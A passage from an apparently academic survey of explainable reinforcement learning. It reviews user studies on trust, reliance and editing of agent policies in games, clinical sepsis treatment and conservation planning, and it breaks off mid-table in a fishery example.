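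Fernandes and Sardinha think people hear a spoken intention as a promise and feel let down when the agent breaks it. The quality of the computer voices, which varied between browsers, could also have lowered the ratings. Ratings for text may not have fallen in the same way, partly because some people did not notice the text until the later rounds. If the researchers are right about broken promises, an accurate report of a policy's current choice can still mislead a teammate about what comes next. An agent's explanations would be more useful if it committed to a subtask for several seconds.

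### Editing a teammate's policy

People who notice a flaw in a teammate's behavior may also want to correct it. Paleja, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems*, describe an example from another Overcooked kitchen, where passing ingredients across a central counter is an efficient strategy. When a person tried this with a publicly available agent, the agent froze for about 80% of the remaining time and the team scored nothing. When the person adapted to the agent by working separately, the team scored 40.

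The researchers trained a differentiable tree that makes strict yes-or-no decisions based on 13 facts, such as what each player is holding and the state of the pots. Each leaf gives probabilities for whole tasks, such as "get an onion". The tree began with 256 leaves, but pruning redundant and unreachable branches left only two in one kitchen and three in the other.

The 50 participants were aged 18 to 32, and most were engineering students. The researchers assigned ten to each of five conditions:

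| Condition | Agent's policy | What happened between rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Edit | Tree | The participant viewed and changed the tree |
| Retrain | Tree | The agent trained for five minutes using recent play, then the participant viewed the tree |
| View | Tree | The participant viewed the tree, which stayed the same |
| Hidden | Same tree as in "View" | The participant saw nothing |
| Black box | Neural network | The participant saw nothing |

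Editors could add or remove tests, choose different facts for them, and change the actions and probabilities in the leaves. They had no time limit and could expand the tree up to 16 leaves. Everyone played four rounds in each of two kitchens. In Forced Coordination, a barrier separates the partners, so they have to pass items to each other. In Optional Collaboration, either partner can cook alone, but soups that mix onions and tomatoes earn more, and sharing ingredients helps partners make them.

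Comparing "View" with "Hidden" is the fairest test of readability, because both groups worked with the same agent and only the "View" group saw its tree diagram. Seeing the tree brought no measurable gain in either kitchen. With ten people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The trees were also so small that people may have worked out the agent's habits by playing with it, in which case the diagram would have told them little new.

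In Optional Collaboration, editors scored significantly higher than people who could only view the tree, both in their best round and in the final round, when the researchers had told everyone to aim for their highest score. Editors also improved significantly over the four rounds. So did the "Retrain" group, which suggests that an agent can also improve between rounds without a person editing it. In Forced Coordination, editing had no significant benefit and no group improved significantly, although several editors beat the black-box group's highest score in the last two rounds.

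Usability ratings for the editing tool varied widely, with an average of 58 and a standard deviation of 28. Some participants rated it above 75 and others below 35. In Optional Collaboration, people who already knew about decision trees improved more. Many doctors and biologists know less about decision trees than engineering students do, so they might need a different tool or some training to make useful changes.

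### Why the black box scored best

The black-box group had the highest scores overall. In Forced Coordination, it did significantly better than all four groups with trees, judged by each person's best round. In Optional Collaboration, it did significantly better than every group except the editors. These results alone do not show that people work better with an opaque teammate, or even that opacity does no harm.

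However, the neural network was already the stronger agent. Before the study, the researchers tested each policy with the simulated partner from its training:

| Kitchen | Tree | Neural network | Network's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced Coordination | 315 | 403 | 28% |
| Optional Collaboration | 171 | 295 | 72% |

The black box therefore differed from the trees in both readability and skill, and the experiment cannot separate their effects, as Paleja and colleagues acknowledge. A fairer comparison would have used an earlier, weaker version of the network that scored about the same as the tree, so that the agents' initial strength could not explain any remaining difference.

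The confound reflects a practical problem, since the researchers found readable teammates harder to train. In 2024, a user choosing between these two agents would have had to give up some performance to get the readable one. In Optional Collaboration, editing seems to have recovered part of that loss, because the editors began with a much weaker agent and the black box's remaining lead over them was not significant. However, groups of ten are too small to show that the two were equally good.

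None of the groups came close to the score that cooperation could achieve in that kitchen. Two simple handwritten programs that shared ingredients scored 408 together, while two that worked separately scored 306. The black box scored 295 with its simulated partner and had apparently learned to cook well without cooperating, so its success in the study is weak evidence of good teamwork.

### Judging an agent that has changed

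People who correct a neural policy have to judge the result from its behaviour, because they can't see the change directly as they could in an edited tree. *Assessing Policy Updates* describes an experiment with 280 people on how best to help users make this judgement. Participants guided an agent through a grid where it collected coloured balls and tried to avoid lava. In each of five rounds, they marked actions they disagreed with, and the software proposed the policy from its bank that best matched their corrections.

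Following people's corrections did not always improve the agent. In one group, the system adopted every update automatically, and only 65% of the updates raised the agent's average score over 18 different boards. People in the other three groups watched the old and new policies side by side before deciding which to keep. One group saw them on the board where they had just corrected the agent, another on a random board, and the third on the board where the two policies' scores differed most.

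The choice of board mattered most when an update was harmful. People who saw the most revealing board made the right choice 73% of the time, compared with 42% for those who saw the board they had corrected. The second figure is below the 50% expected from guessing, which fits the researchers' expectation that people tend to assume their feedback has helped.

Showing people the corrected board did help when an update had improved the agent on that board. In those cases, 90% of the people who saw it chose correctly, compared with 78% of those who saw the most revealing board. Rechecking the original situation is therefore a good way to confirm that a correction worked there, but a poor way to find damage elsewhere. For example, a manager who corrects an agent's quota for one bad year should also check what the agent now does in good years.

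The method is limited because the software needs a formula for the score to find the most revealing board, and domain experts often can't supply one in full. The software could instead search for situations where the two policies behave most differently, as Mone and colleagues do for policies on a Pareto front, and let the expert judge which behaviour is better.

### Deciding whether to hand over control

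After the five rounds, each participant chose whether to play the next round themselves or have the agent play it. A better score in that round earned a larger bonus, so the choice measured their reliance on the agent with money at stake.

People who had seen the most revealing boards chose the agent most often. Their rate differed significantly only from that of people who saw random boards (p = 0.02, one-sided test), not from the rates with corrected boards (p = 0.068) or no demonstration (p = 0.078). Within this group, the people who handed over control had better agents than those who kept it, while the other groups showed no such difference. This is more informative than the rate of delegation, because a high rate is not good in itself.

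This is some of the best evidence in these experiments that the way an agent is presented can help people rely on it more appropriately. The evidence is incomplete, because whether someone should hand over control depends on their own skill as well as the agent's. They should hand it to any agent that plays better than they do, even a mediocre one, and otherwise keep it. A full test would compare each agent's expected score with its user's.

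Participants' satisfaction was a poor guide to which demonstration worked best. People who saw the corrected boards and people who saw the most revealing ones were about equally satisfied with the explanations (4.98 and 4.90). The people who saw the corrected boards were much worse at spotting harmful updates, yet they gave higher ratings for how well the demonstrations showed the effect of their feedback.

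### Finding out why an agent failed

Users who cannot edit or retrain an agent may still be able to change its surroundings. Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, developed explanations that show what the agent needed to find. A world model is a network that predicts how an action will change the environment. Their method uses two of them:

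1. It takes the action that the user expected the agent to choose.
2. The first model predicts the situation that this action would have led to.
3. The second model, which learned from the same experience in reverse order, works backwards to the situation in which the agent would have taken the action.
4. The user sees this situation as an image, next to an image of what the agent actually faced.

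The researchers tested this with a simulated robot that makes coffee from a fictional recipe. They trained it in one fixed layout so that it would fail when they moved, blocked or removed an object. Seventy people saw recordings and snapshots of four failures, and 37 of them also saw the generated images. To identify the cause, participants chose an object and what had happened to it from lists with 16 possible combinations.

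People who saw the generated images found the cause in 65% of cases, compared with 27% for those who didn't, and they took no longer. Even with the images, only 27% were right when the missing object was not essential to the recipe. But the overall difference is large, and it is in correct answers rather than in how well people felt they understood.

Singh and colleagues suggest that their explanations could help people control an agent. For example, someone who knows that the robot failed because the stove had moved could presumably move it back. But their participants only watched recordings, so the experiment provides good evidence about diagnosing failures but not yet about steering.

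The group with generated images also reported more trust (p ≈ 0.034). This result is harder to interpret because both groups watched the same robot fail four times, so it is unclear why one group should have trusted the robot more. Some participants may have been rating the error report instead, since at least one trust question was about "the tool". Knowing when a robot fails is also a reason to trust it in some situations and distrust it in others, and an average trust rating combines the two.

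### Explanations and reported trust outside reinforcement learning

Explanations have also raised reported trust in a related task, Bayesian optimisation. This method searches for good settings, for example for a machine, by building a statistical model from the trials so far and using it to choose the next one. In *Explanation Format Does Not Matter; But Explanations Do* (Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues, 2025), 213 people tuned a simulated machine to produce a soft-boiled egg. They could adjust up to five of six parameters, including the egg's mass and the altitude, and had five attempts per egg.

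Each person cooked three eggs with only the optimiser's recommended values, then three more with an explanation of which parameters to adjust. The explanation was a bar chart, a list of rules or a short text:

| Measure | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Eggs cooked perfectly | 29% | 54% |
| Agreement with "I was able to understand the AI recommendations" (1 to 5) | 3.4 | 3.9 |
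| Total trust score | 58.6 | 61.2 |

All three formats raised trust. The increase was significant but small, at about a quarter of the standard deviation between people. No format did significantly better than the others on any measure, and format made no significant difference in Siu and colleagues' study of specifications either.

The eggs with explanations always came second, so practice may account for part of the improvement. Chakraborty and colleagues also note that participants may have reported more trust and understanding because they were now succeeding. They saw no sign that participants relied too much on the explanations. But the explanations were always truthful, so the experiment could not show whether participants would reject a misleading one.

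Explainability typically has a small effect on trust. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies of many kinds of AI system and found an average correlation of 0.196 between explainability and trust. Differences in explainability therefore account for about 4% of the variation in trust (0.196 squared). The abstract calls the correlation "moderate", but it is weak by the paper's own scale.

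The correlation also varies widely between studies. Based on the paper's estimate of this variation, the true correlation in a new study could plausibly be anywhere from about 0 to 0.4. An experiment needs about 190 people for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.2. The Minecraft building experiment and the two Overcooked experiments each had between 30 and 50, so a null result for trust in any of them is only weak evidence of no effect. The analysis covers only trust, and the correlation for reliance or team performance could be quite different.

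The link may exist partly because people trust what they feel they understand. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), participants rated an AI system with and without explanations written by a language model. The explanations raised trust by 0.255 points. In a statistical analysis, greater perceived understanding accounted for 0.239 of this increase. But people can wrongly feel that they understand something, as the overconfident readers in Siu and colleagues' study did.

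Expertise may offer some protection against misplaced trust. In *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025), people made loan decisions with help from AI systems of differing quality. Average trust rose from 2.98 out of 5 without explanations to 4.22 with interactive ones. The explanations influenced novices most, while experts' trust better matched each system's quality. These results are preliminary.

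### Where trust, reliance and performance part

The Minecraft experiment shows most clearly that explanations can improve people's opinion of an agent without improving the team's performance. When participants could see the robot's trees, they rated it as more intelligent, felt closer to it and thought they worked together better. Novices and experts gave similar ratings, even though the trees did not help the novices and explanations slowed the experts down. Trust ratings rose significantly only among people who saw just the tree that chose the robot's actions.

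The program was the same in every round, so the robot was equally intelligent with and without visible trees. The higher ratings may have corrected an earlier underestimate, or the diagrams may just have impressed participants. The experiment had no measure that could distinguish these possibilities.

In the experiment with editable trees, ratings matched performance more closely, but only in one kitchen. In Optional Collaboration, participants trusted the black box more than the hidden tree, and editors rated the teamwork as more fluent than the hidden-tree group did. The editors' ratings did not differ significantly from the black-box group's. In Forced Coordination, the black box scored significantly higher than every tree, yet ratings did not differ significantly between any groups.

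The table puts reported attitudes next to what people did and achieved:

| Comparison | Reported attitude | Reliance | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minecraft experts, with explanations or without | Better ratings with the trees | Not measured | Slower with explanations |
| Overcooked, speech or no explanations | Weaker bond with speech | Not measured | No significant difference |
| Forced Coordination, black box or trees | No significant difference | Not measured | Higher with the black box |
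| Policy updates, most revealing board or corrected board | Similar satisfaction | Slightly more delegation, not significant | Far better at rejecting harmful updates |
| Coffee robot, with generated images or without | More trust | Not measured | Better at finding the cause of failure |
| Egg machine, with explanations or without | More trust | Mixed: many successful users tried values outside the suggested ranges | More perfect eggs |

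Reliance is the least studied of the three, and measuring it requires an agent that is sometimes right and sometimes wrong. If an agent is always right, a person who accepts everything it does looks perfectly calibrated. The Minecraft robot was helpful throughout, the advice about eggs was always truthful, and the coffee robot failed every time. Only the experiment on policy updates mixed good and bad changes and then let people act on their judgement, but its participants judged the agent by watching it and never read its policy.

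## Studies with clinicians

Researchers have studied doctors' use of advice from reinforcement learning more directly than that of any other domain experts. Most of this work concerns sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors often disagree about the right treatment, and a patient may die even after the best possible care, so it is hard to tell good advice from bad.

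### The sepsis task

Sepsis can cause dangerously low blood pressure, which leaves the organs short of blood. The main treatments are intravenous fluids and vasopressors to restore blood pressure, which may be followed by diuretics to remove excess fluid before it harms the organs (*Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, 2026). Doctors have to keep adjusting the doses, and each dose affects what the patient needs next.

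The best-known agent for this task is the AI Clinician, which Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues published in 2018. They divided intensive-care records into four-hour steps and defined 750 patient states and 25 combinations of doses. An algorithm estimated from the records how patients respond to each treatment, then calculated the policy with the highest expected reward. Tang and colleagues later used this set-up of states and doses for their set-valued policies.

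The resulting policy is a table with one recommended treatment per state. Doctors can't easily read it because each state is a statistical cluster of nearly 50 measurements and has no clinical name.

### Why past records can mislead

An agent can't experiment on patients, so it learns from treatments that doctors chose, sometimes for reasons missing from the records. In particular, doctors treat the sickest patients most aggressively. Suppose a treatment lowers the death rate from 50% to 40% among severely ill patients and from 5% to 4% among mildly ill ones:

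| | Severely ill | Mildly ill | Overall death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated | 360 of 900 die | 4 of 100 die | 36.4% |
| Untreated | 50 of 100 die | 45 of 900 die | 9.5% |

The treatment helps both groups, yet treated patients die almost four times as often as untreated patients. An algorithm without data on severity would learn never to treat anyone. *Trajectory Inspection* (Ji, Oberst and colleagues, 2020) cites evidence of this risk from sepsis research, in which a policy of giving no drugs received a high estimated value compared with doctors' practice.

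Testing a finished policy on past records is also difficult. Off-policy evaluation uses data collected under one policy to estimate how another would perform. A common method, weighted importance sampling, gives the most weight to patients whose doctors happened to act as the new policy would have, and there may be very few of them. If doctors agree with the policy half the time, only about one patient in 1,000 receives matching treatment at all ten of ten decisions, so 20,000 records provide about 20 such patients. The method also can't correct for anything the records leave out. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, therefore regards a high score on past records as an early result that does not show the policy would improve care.

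### Inspecting simulated patients

Ji and colleagues, a team that includes a physician, looked for faults that such scores can hide. They rebuilt the AI Clinician from 20,090 intensive-care admissions and then followed these steps:

1. They searched for patients for whom the policy recommended unusually aggressive treatment or the model predicted a surprisingly good outcome.
2. They simulated five possible courses for each chosen patient under the policy.
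3. They compared these with the patient's actual course and medical notes.

One patient was recovering well from heart surgery, and her doctors had greatly reduced or stopped her fluids and vasopressors. The policy restarted both at larger doses, which would probably have increased her risk of fluid in the lungs. In two of the five simulations, she left intensive care within four hours of receiving vasopressors. Doctors would normally wean a patient off these drugs and monitor her before she leaves.

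Another patient had advanced lung cancer and died. All five simulations predicted he would survive at least 90 days, although neither fluids nor vasopressors treat cancer.

These cases led the researchers to check the full dataset, where they found several problems:

- **Early discharge:** The records covered at most 20 steps. The software treated patients still in intensive care at that point as if they had left, and added their eventual survival or death as the outcome. The model had no information about how long a patient had been there, so it overestimated the chance of leaving at earlier steps.
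- **Discharge on vasopressors:** Each step recorded the highest dose given during those four hours, even if the patient came off the drug soon afterwards. Among stays that ended in discharge and survival, 4.9% ended on vasopressors in the training records, compared with 52.8% in the simulations.
- **Small samples:** In the surgical patient's state, doctors had used the recommended treatment only six times, and all six patients survived. With the most common treatment, 148 of 161 survived. If the two treatments were equally good, there would still be about a 60% chance of six survivors out of six.

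This is a strong example of what domain experts can achieve by inspecting a policy. Anyone who works in intensive care could question the discharge of a patient on vasopressors without knowing any machine learning, although tracing the cause took programming skill. But Ji and colleagues did not train a corrected agent, so they did not show that fixing these faults would produce a better policy. They also chose suspicious cases, so the two patients are weak evidence of how often the policy's advice is unreasonable.

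### Agreement and acceptability

Li, Albert-Smet and Faisal (2020), in *Optimizing Medical Treatment for Sepsis in Intensive Care*, compared agents' doses with those of three intensive-care consultants. The consultants reviewed the records of ten patients and entered the doses they would give, along with how uncertain they were. The researchers then calculated three measures:

- The P-score measures agreement, based on how likely the consultants would be to choose a given dose.
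- The C-score measures acceptability, as the share of consultants whose range of uncertainty includes the dose.
- The zero count is the share of decisions for which the dose falls outside all three consultants' ranges.

They applied these measures to the treatment in the patient's record, to the AI Clinician, and to a new agent that uses the patient's whole history:

| Source of the dose | Fluids: P-score | Fluids: C-score | Fluids: zero count | Vasopressors: P-score | Vasopressors: C-score | Vasopressors: zero count |
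|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment in the record | 0.454 | 0.578 | 0.133 | 0.584 | 0.700 | 0.033 |
| AI Clinician | 0.434 | 0.622 | 0.100 | 0.286 | 0.467 | 0.233 |
| New agent | 0.448 | 0.644 | 0.033 | 0.488 | 0.644 | 0.033 |

The clearest result is that the consultants often found the AI Clinician's vasopressor doses unacceptable. The differences between the two agents are much smaller for fluids. If there were 30 decisions, which is consistent with the figures, the agents' C-scores for fluids differ by only two judgements out of 90.

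In 42% of judgements, the consultants also rejected the fluid dose the patient had actually received, so acceptability depends heavily on which doctor is asked. Acceptability is also a poor measure of quality, because an agent that copied typical practice would score well without improving anything. The researchers acknowledge that advice has to be close enough to normal practice to seem safe but different enough to improve care.

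### Ignoring, following and negotiating

Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (*Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, 2023) asked 24 intensive-care clinicians to think aloud as they made decisions about four real patients from a database. The study used advice from another rebuilt version of the AI Clinician, and the researchers chose cases in which this advice differed from what doctors had most often done.

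Each clinician treated one patient without advice and one with a written recommendation. For the third patient, they also saw a chart of the measurements used to assign the patient to a particular state. For the fourth, they saw a chart comparing five treatments by estimated value and how often doctors had used them.

The recordings revealed four patterns:

| Pattern | Clinicians | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
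| Ignore | 7 | Kept to their own judgement in every case |
| Negotiate | 12 | Adopted some parts of the advice and changed, rejected or delayed others |
| Consider | 3 | Either followed the advice completely or ignored it, depending on the case |
| Trust | 2 | Accepted at least part of the advice in every case |

One clinician who negotiated had no strong objection to a small dose of vasopressor but wanted to try fluids first and wait a couple of hours. Another agreed that a patient needed fluids and was willing to let the AI decide how much. Counting how often clinicians follow advice would miss this kind of influence.

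The explanations changed clinicians' opinions of the AI more than their decisions. Clinicians rated the AI's usefulness 0.83 points higher on a seven-point scale when the written recommendation came with the chart of measurements than when it appeared alone. But they made the recommended choice about 42% of the time when they saw the recommendation, with or without a chart, and 33% of the time when they had no advice. Each condition had 24 decisions, so this difference amounts to only two decisions. Clinicians always saw the charts after the plain recommendation, so growing familiarity with the system may have contributed to the higher ratings.

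The chart of measurements also did not explain why patients in a given state should receive the recommended treatment. It showed only why the software had assigned a patient to that state. One clinician could not see why low blood urea would favour fluids over vasopressors, and rejected the advice.

The system's third level of fluids was only 75 millilitres over four hours, which one clinician compared to "sprinkling water on her". The researchers had copied the dose levels from the AI Clinician, which divided the recorded doses into groups with equal numbers of doses, without regard to what doctors normally order. Eleven clinicians said they would want more information from the bedside, such as an ultrasound scan, before deciding.

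This study can't show which clinicians were right to ignore the advice, because nobody knew the best treatment for these patients. The clinicians also all came from one academic hospital system.

### Prescribing with and without explanations

A larger experiment by Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, measured doses directly. Eighty-six intensive-care doctors each prescribed for 16 written cases. Depending on the case, they saw no advice, the doses other doctors had prescribed, the AI's doses, or the AI's doses with a list of the measurements that had most influenced those doses.

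The table shows how far each kind of information shifted prescriptions from those of doctors who saw no advice:

| Information | Fluids (ml per hour) | Vasopressors (micrograms per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI's doses | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI's doses with an explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

Only the shifts with AI advice were statistically significant, and the explanation did not increase them. Doctors who rated the explanations as more useful did not follow the explained advice more closely, which suggests that researchers should not use doctors' ratings to predict their behavior. The explanation was very basic, though, and a better one might have had more effect. The experiment also measured how far doses moved but not whether they improved.

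### Telling good advice from bad

To test whether doctors accept the right advice, researchers need cases with some standard for judging that advice. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, created such cases in a simulated ward, with a mannequin as the patient and a researcher as the nurse. Thirty-eight doctors each treated six simulated patients. They prescribed doses, saw advice supposedly from an AI, and prescribed again. They then said whether they would stop a machine from carrying out the advice.

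The researchers wrote all the advice themselves. Four recommendations per doctor were safe, and two were unsafe because the doses were extremely high or low. A companion paper, *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (2024), reports that other doctors who tested the cases beforehand agreed with 93% of these labels.

Doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The first figure rises to 92% if it includes doctors who asked for a senior or second opinion. Doctors therefore accepted safe recommendations more often, but they would have let about one in six unsafe ones go ahead unless a colleague intervened. Subtler errors would probably be harder to catch.

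The half of the doctors whose eye movements were tracked looked at the AI's screen more when its advice was unsafe, but they did not look at its explanations more, so there was no sign that doctors used the explanations as a safety check. The explanations included the kinds an RL system could realistically provide, such as how much better the recommended action was than the alternatives. The nurse also challenged each doctor's decision about one unsafe recommendation, following a script, and persuaded two junior doctors to let the recommendation go ahead.

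*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these experiments, which used real but imperfect advice. The model is simpler than an RL agent. It finds the 100 most similar situations in past records and recommends the treatment with the lowest death rate among them. On the records of 6,928 other patients, its recommendations had a higher estimated value than doctors' actual decisions, but this advantage disappeared in some kinds of complex case.

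The researchers then gave complex written cases to 228 critical-care physicians in the US. Each case had 14 to 16 possible treatments, which five specialists had rated without seeing the model's output. The table shows how often physicians chose a treatment with the top rating, and how often they would have done so by always following the advice:

| Advice | Physicians' choices | Always following the advice |
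|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | Not applicable |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

No type of advice produced a significant improvement over no advice, although the single recommendation came close (p = 0.077) and did significantly better than the list of options to avoid. The list of options to consider resembles the menu of a set-valued policy, but without any limit on how bad a listed option could be. Some physicians were frustrated when the options conflicted.

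The single recommendation was usually poor, yet physicians who saw it did much better than the advice itself. They chose exactly the recommended treatment in 26.8% of cases, compared with 8.0% among unaided physicians, and this increase was not significantly different for good and poor advice. What did depend on quality was how often they chose a neighbouring treatment, such as the same amount of fluid with a different use of vasopressors:

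| Quality of the single recommendation | Neighbouring treatment, unaided | Neighbouring treatment, with advice |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 48.7% | 21.3% |
| Poor | 25.5% | 38.8% |

When the advice was poor, these neighbouring treatments were much more likely than more distant ones to have the top rating. Sivaraman and colleagues suggest that surprising advice led physicians to reconsider the case and adjust their plan, much as clinicians negotiated in the 2023 study. This seems plausible, but there were only six cases, so the benefit may depend on how close the best treatments happened to be to the recommended ones.

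Written cases also leave out much of a physician's work. The physicians could not examine the patient or see how a treatment worked before choosing the next one, and they typically took under two minutes per decision. The specialists' ratings are a reasonable standard, but they measure expert opinion rather than survival.

### From a learned policy to a treatment rule

Doctors may find it easier to assess an agent that makes just one kind of decision. Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, trained an agent to decide each hour whether to start vasopressin, a second drug for patients whose blood pressure stays low on the standard vasopressor, norepinephrine. It learned from 3,608 patients in California. The researchers then compared its recommendations with the treatment of 10,217 patients at 227 other US hospitals:

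| | Doctors | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Patients started on vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Typical norepinephrine dose at that point (micrograms per kg per minute) | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Typical time since shock began | 5 hours | 4 hours |

The odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower when doctors' decisions matched the agent's, after adjustment for recorded differences between patients. If the death rate were 40% when decisions did not match, it would be about 35% when they did.

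The researchers call the policy a rule, but it is not readable in the sense used here, because they needed a separate method to show which measurements mattered. Its main advice, to start vasopressin earlier and in more patients, is still easy to understand. Doctors can debate and test this advice without using the agent.

The researchers have good reasons to be cautious. They ran several checks for hidden differences between patients, but such checks can't rule those differences out. *ABC'S of AI* (2026), a guide for clinicians, considers the benefit larger than expected. Earlier randomised trials of vasopressin and similar drugs found a relative risk of death of 0.95, with a plausible range of 0.87 to 1.04. The fall from 40% to 35% is a relative risk of about 0.88, near the bottom of that range. In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital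 mortality*, critical-care physician Natalie Achamallah also warns that the study does not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do.

*Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* describes VASSPR, a randomised trial of when to start vasopressin. The trial assigns 13 hospitals to start it when the dose of other vasopressors reaches the equivalent of either 0.1 or 0.4 micrograms of norepinephrine per kilogram per minute. Doctors can still depart from the threshold for individual patients. If the lower threshold saves lives, hospitals could adopt it as a simple rule, but the result would not show whether the agent's individual recommendations add any benefit.

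Testing that would require a trial of the agent itself. Its developers plan to use it in real clinical settings, according to HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock*. As Zhao points out, doctors may accept, change, delay or ignore an agent's advice, so a trial would measure the combined policy of doctor and agent. The researchers would need to record both what the agent recommended and what the patient received.

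## Case reports from ecology, particle accelerators and automated laboratories

Clinical researchers have at least recorded how doctors respond to an agent's advice, whereas reports from ecology, accelerator physics and materials science mostly describe what a team built and how well it performed. The people who inspected the results had usually produced them. These reports can show what an expert might learn from a readable model, but not how many experts outside the team would learn it.

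### Merging states in conservation problems

Conservation planners can sometimes describe a species' recovery as an MDP small enough to solve exactly, without trial and error. The solution is a table that lists one action per state and can have thousands of rows. In *Solving K-MDPs*, Ferrer-Mestres, Dietterich and colleagues (2020) report that their field rarely applies these solutions and that experts they worked with found them puzzling. They propose the K-MDP, a simplified MDP with at most K states, where the user chooses K.

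Their most successful algorithm puts two states in the same group only if the best action is the same in both and their values fall in the same band. The band number is V\*(s)/d rounded up to a whole number, where V\*(s) is the state's value under the best policy and d is the width of a band. The two-level fishery would stay as it is, because the best action is to fish in one state and to wait in the other. For larger problems, the method works as follows:

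1. It solves the original MDP.
2. It searches for the narrowest bands that give at most K groups.
3. It builds a small MDP in which each group's rewards and transition probabilities are averages over its members.
4. It solves the small MDP and applies each group's action to all the original states in that group.
5. It reports the value loss, which is the largest shortfall from the best policy in any original state.

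The main example concerns sea otters and northern abalone, a shellfish. Both are endangered in British Columbia, and because otters eat abalone, helping one species can harm the other. Managers can introduce otters, reduce abalone poaching, remove surplus otters, or combine the last two at half strength. The algorithm reduced 819 states to ten, with a value loss of less than 2.8%. A diagram of the policy then needs ten nodes instead of 819, and at most 210 arrows instead of 2,819.

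All the states in a group share a best action, so a manager who labelled each group with that action would follow the original policy exactly and lose nothing. The loss arises because the algorithm solves an averaged model, and a different action can be best in that model. Besides a list of actions, the method provides a small model of how the ecosystem moves from one group to the next. Ferrer-Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that this model is approximate, because the next group depends on which original state the ecosystem is in. Someone who reads the arrows between groups as forecasts could therefore be misled even if the value loss is zero.

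Some policies can't be made this small. A model of an invasive mosquito on three islands had 6,097 states and 17 actions. The algorithm reduced it to 102 states with a loss of 0.7%. It found no grouping with ten states because the best policy uses more than ten different actions.

### A better search for groups

The original algorithm finds the band width by repeated halving. If a width gives few enough groups, it tries a narrower one, and otherwise a wider one. This would be reliable if wider bands never produced more groups, but Yang, Cho and Chades (2026), in *Windowed A-K-MDP*, show that they can. Their example has two states with the same best action and values of 2 and 3:

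| Band width d | Band of the state worth 2 | Band of the state worth 3 | Number of groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the user allows only one group, a search that tries a width of 2 will fail there, move on to wider bands and never try 1.5. In this example, both acceptable widths merge the same two states, so skipping 1.5 doesn't change the result. But with three states worth 3, 5 and 8 and a limit of two groups, the halving search ends at a width of about 4, which merges the states worth 5 and 8. It misses the widths from 2.5 to just under 3, which merge the states worth 3 and 5.

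The new algorithm calculates every width at which the grouping can change, within a window around the old search's answer. It then tests each distinct grouping, up to a maximum of 96. The algorithm, published in September 2026, lowered the value loss in 25 of 33 cases and tied with the old search in the other eight. It could not have done worse, because it includes the old answer among its candidates. The 33 cases are not independent tests, because they come from only ten models with different limits on the number of groups.

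Some improvements were large. In a 162-state model of the Gouldian finch with a limit of 13 groups, the loss fell from 14.4 to zero. For the otters and abalone, a combined search over many limits found six groups that reproduce the original policy in every state.

### Whether a small model is an understandable one

Yang and colleagues caution that "compactness alone does not establish interpretability". The grouping rule illustrates this because it sorts states by best action and value, neither of which a manager can observe in the field, and one group may contain quite different combinations of otters and abalone. A manager with a new survey would need a lookup table or a program to find the current group. Yang and colleagues could not easily have described their six groups in ecological terms, because their copy of the model lacked the file that gives each state's coordinates.

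An older otter model is easier to use in this respect. *Which States Matter?* (2012) describes a policy that covers every population size with 13 states. The policy is to reintroduce otters when the population is small and to reduce oil-spill damage when it exceeds 497. A manager can compare that threshold directly with a count, although the count may be wrong.

*Interpretable Solutions for Stochastic Dynamic Programming* (2024), from the same group as the 2020 paper, describes an otter and abalone model with only five states and a loss of 1%. But in a problem about choosing nature reserves, the solution remained hard to interpret even after a large reduction.

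The abstract of *K-N-MOMDPs* (Ferrer-Mestres, Dietterich and colleagues, 2021), which extends the approach to adaptive management, makes a more confident claim. It describes policy graphs of four to six nodes that "can be easily interpreted by human decision-makers". This is plausible for such small graphs, but it needs to be tested experimentally. The 2020 paper left tests with domain experts and behavioural scientists to future work, and measuring interpretability is still one of the aims of a student project that Monash University advertises under the title *explainability and compact representation k mdps*.

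### What a fishing policy taught its developers

Montealegre-Mora, Boettiger and colleagues (2025), a team that included fish population specialists, examined learned policies to see how they might improve ordinary harvest rules. *Using Machine Learning to Inform Harvest Control Rule Design in Complex Fishery* simulates walleye, a freshwater fish that Alberta manages through special harvest licences in about 30 lakes. In the model, each year has a 2.5% chance of producing 10 to 30 times the usual number of young fish. The manager sees a survey of the stock's total weight, with an error of about 10%, and chooses what share of the fish to catch.

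The researchers compared three kinds of fixed rule with two neural policies. One network saw only the stock's total weight, and the other also saw the average weight of a fish. They trained or tuned the policies separately for three goals: the largest total catch, a steady catch, and a catch of trophy fish, where only fish older than ten count. These are the average scores over 500 simulations of 1,000 years (scores are comparable only within a column):

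| Policy | Total catch | Steady catch | Trophy fish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant share, tuned | 237 | 401 | 96 |
| Precautionary rule, standard settings | 229 | 365 | 91 |
| Precautionary rule, tuned | 253 | 402 | 89 |
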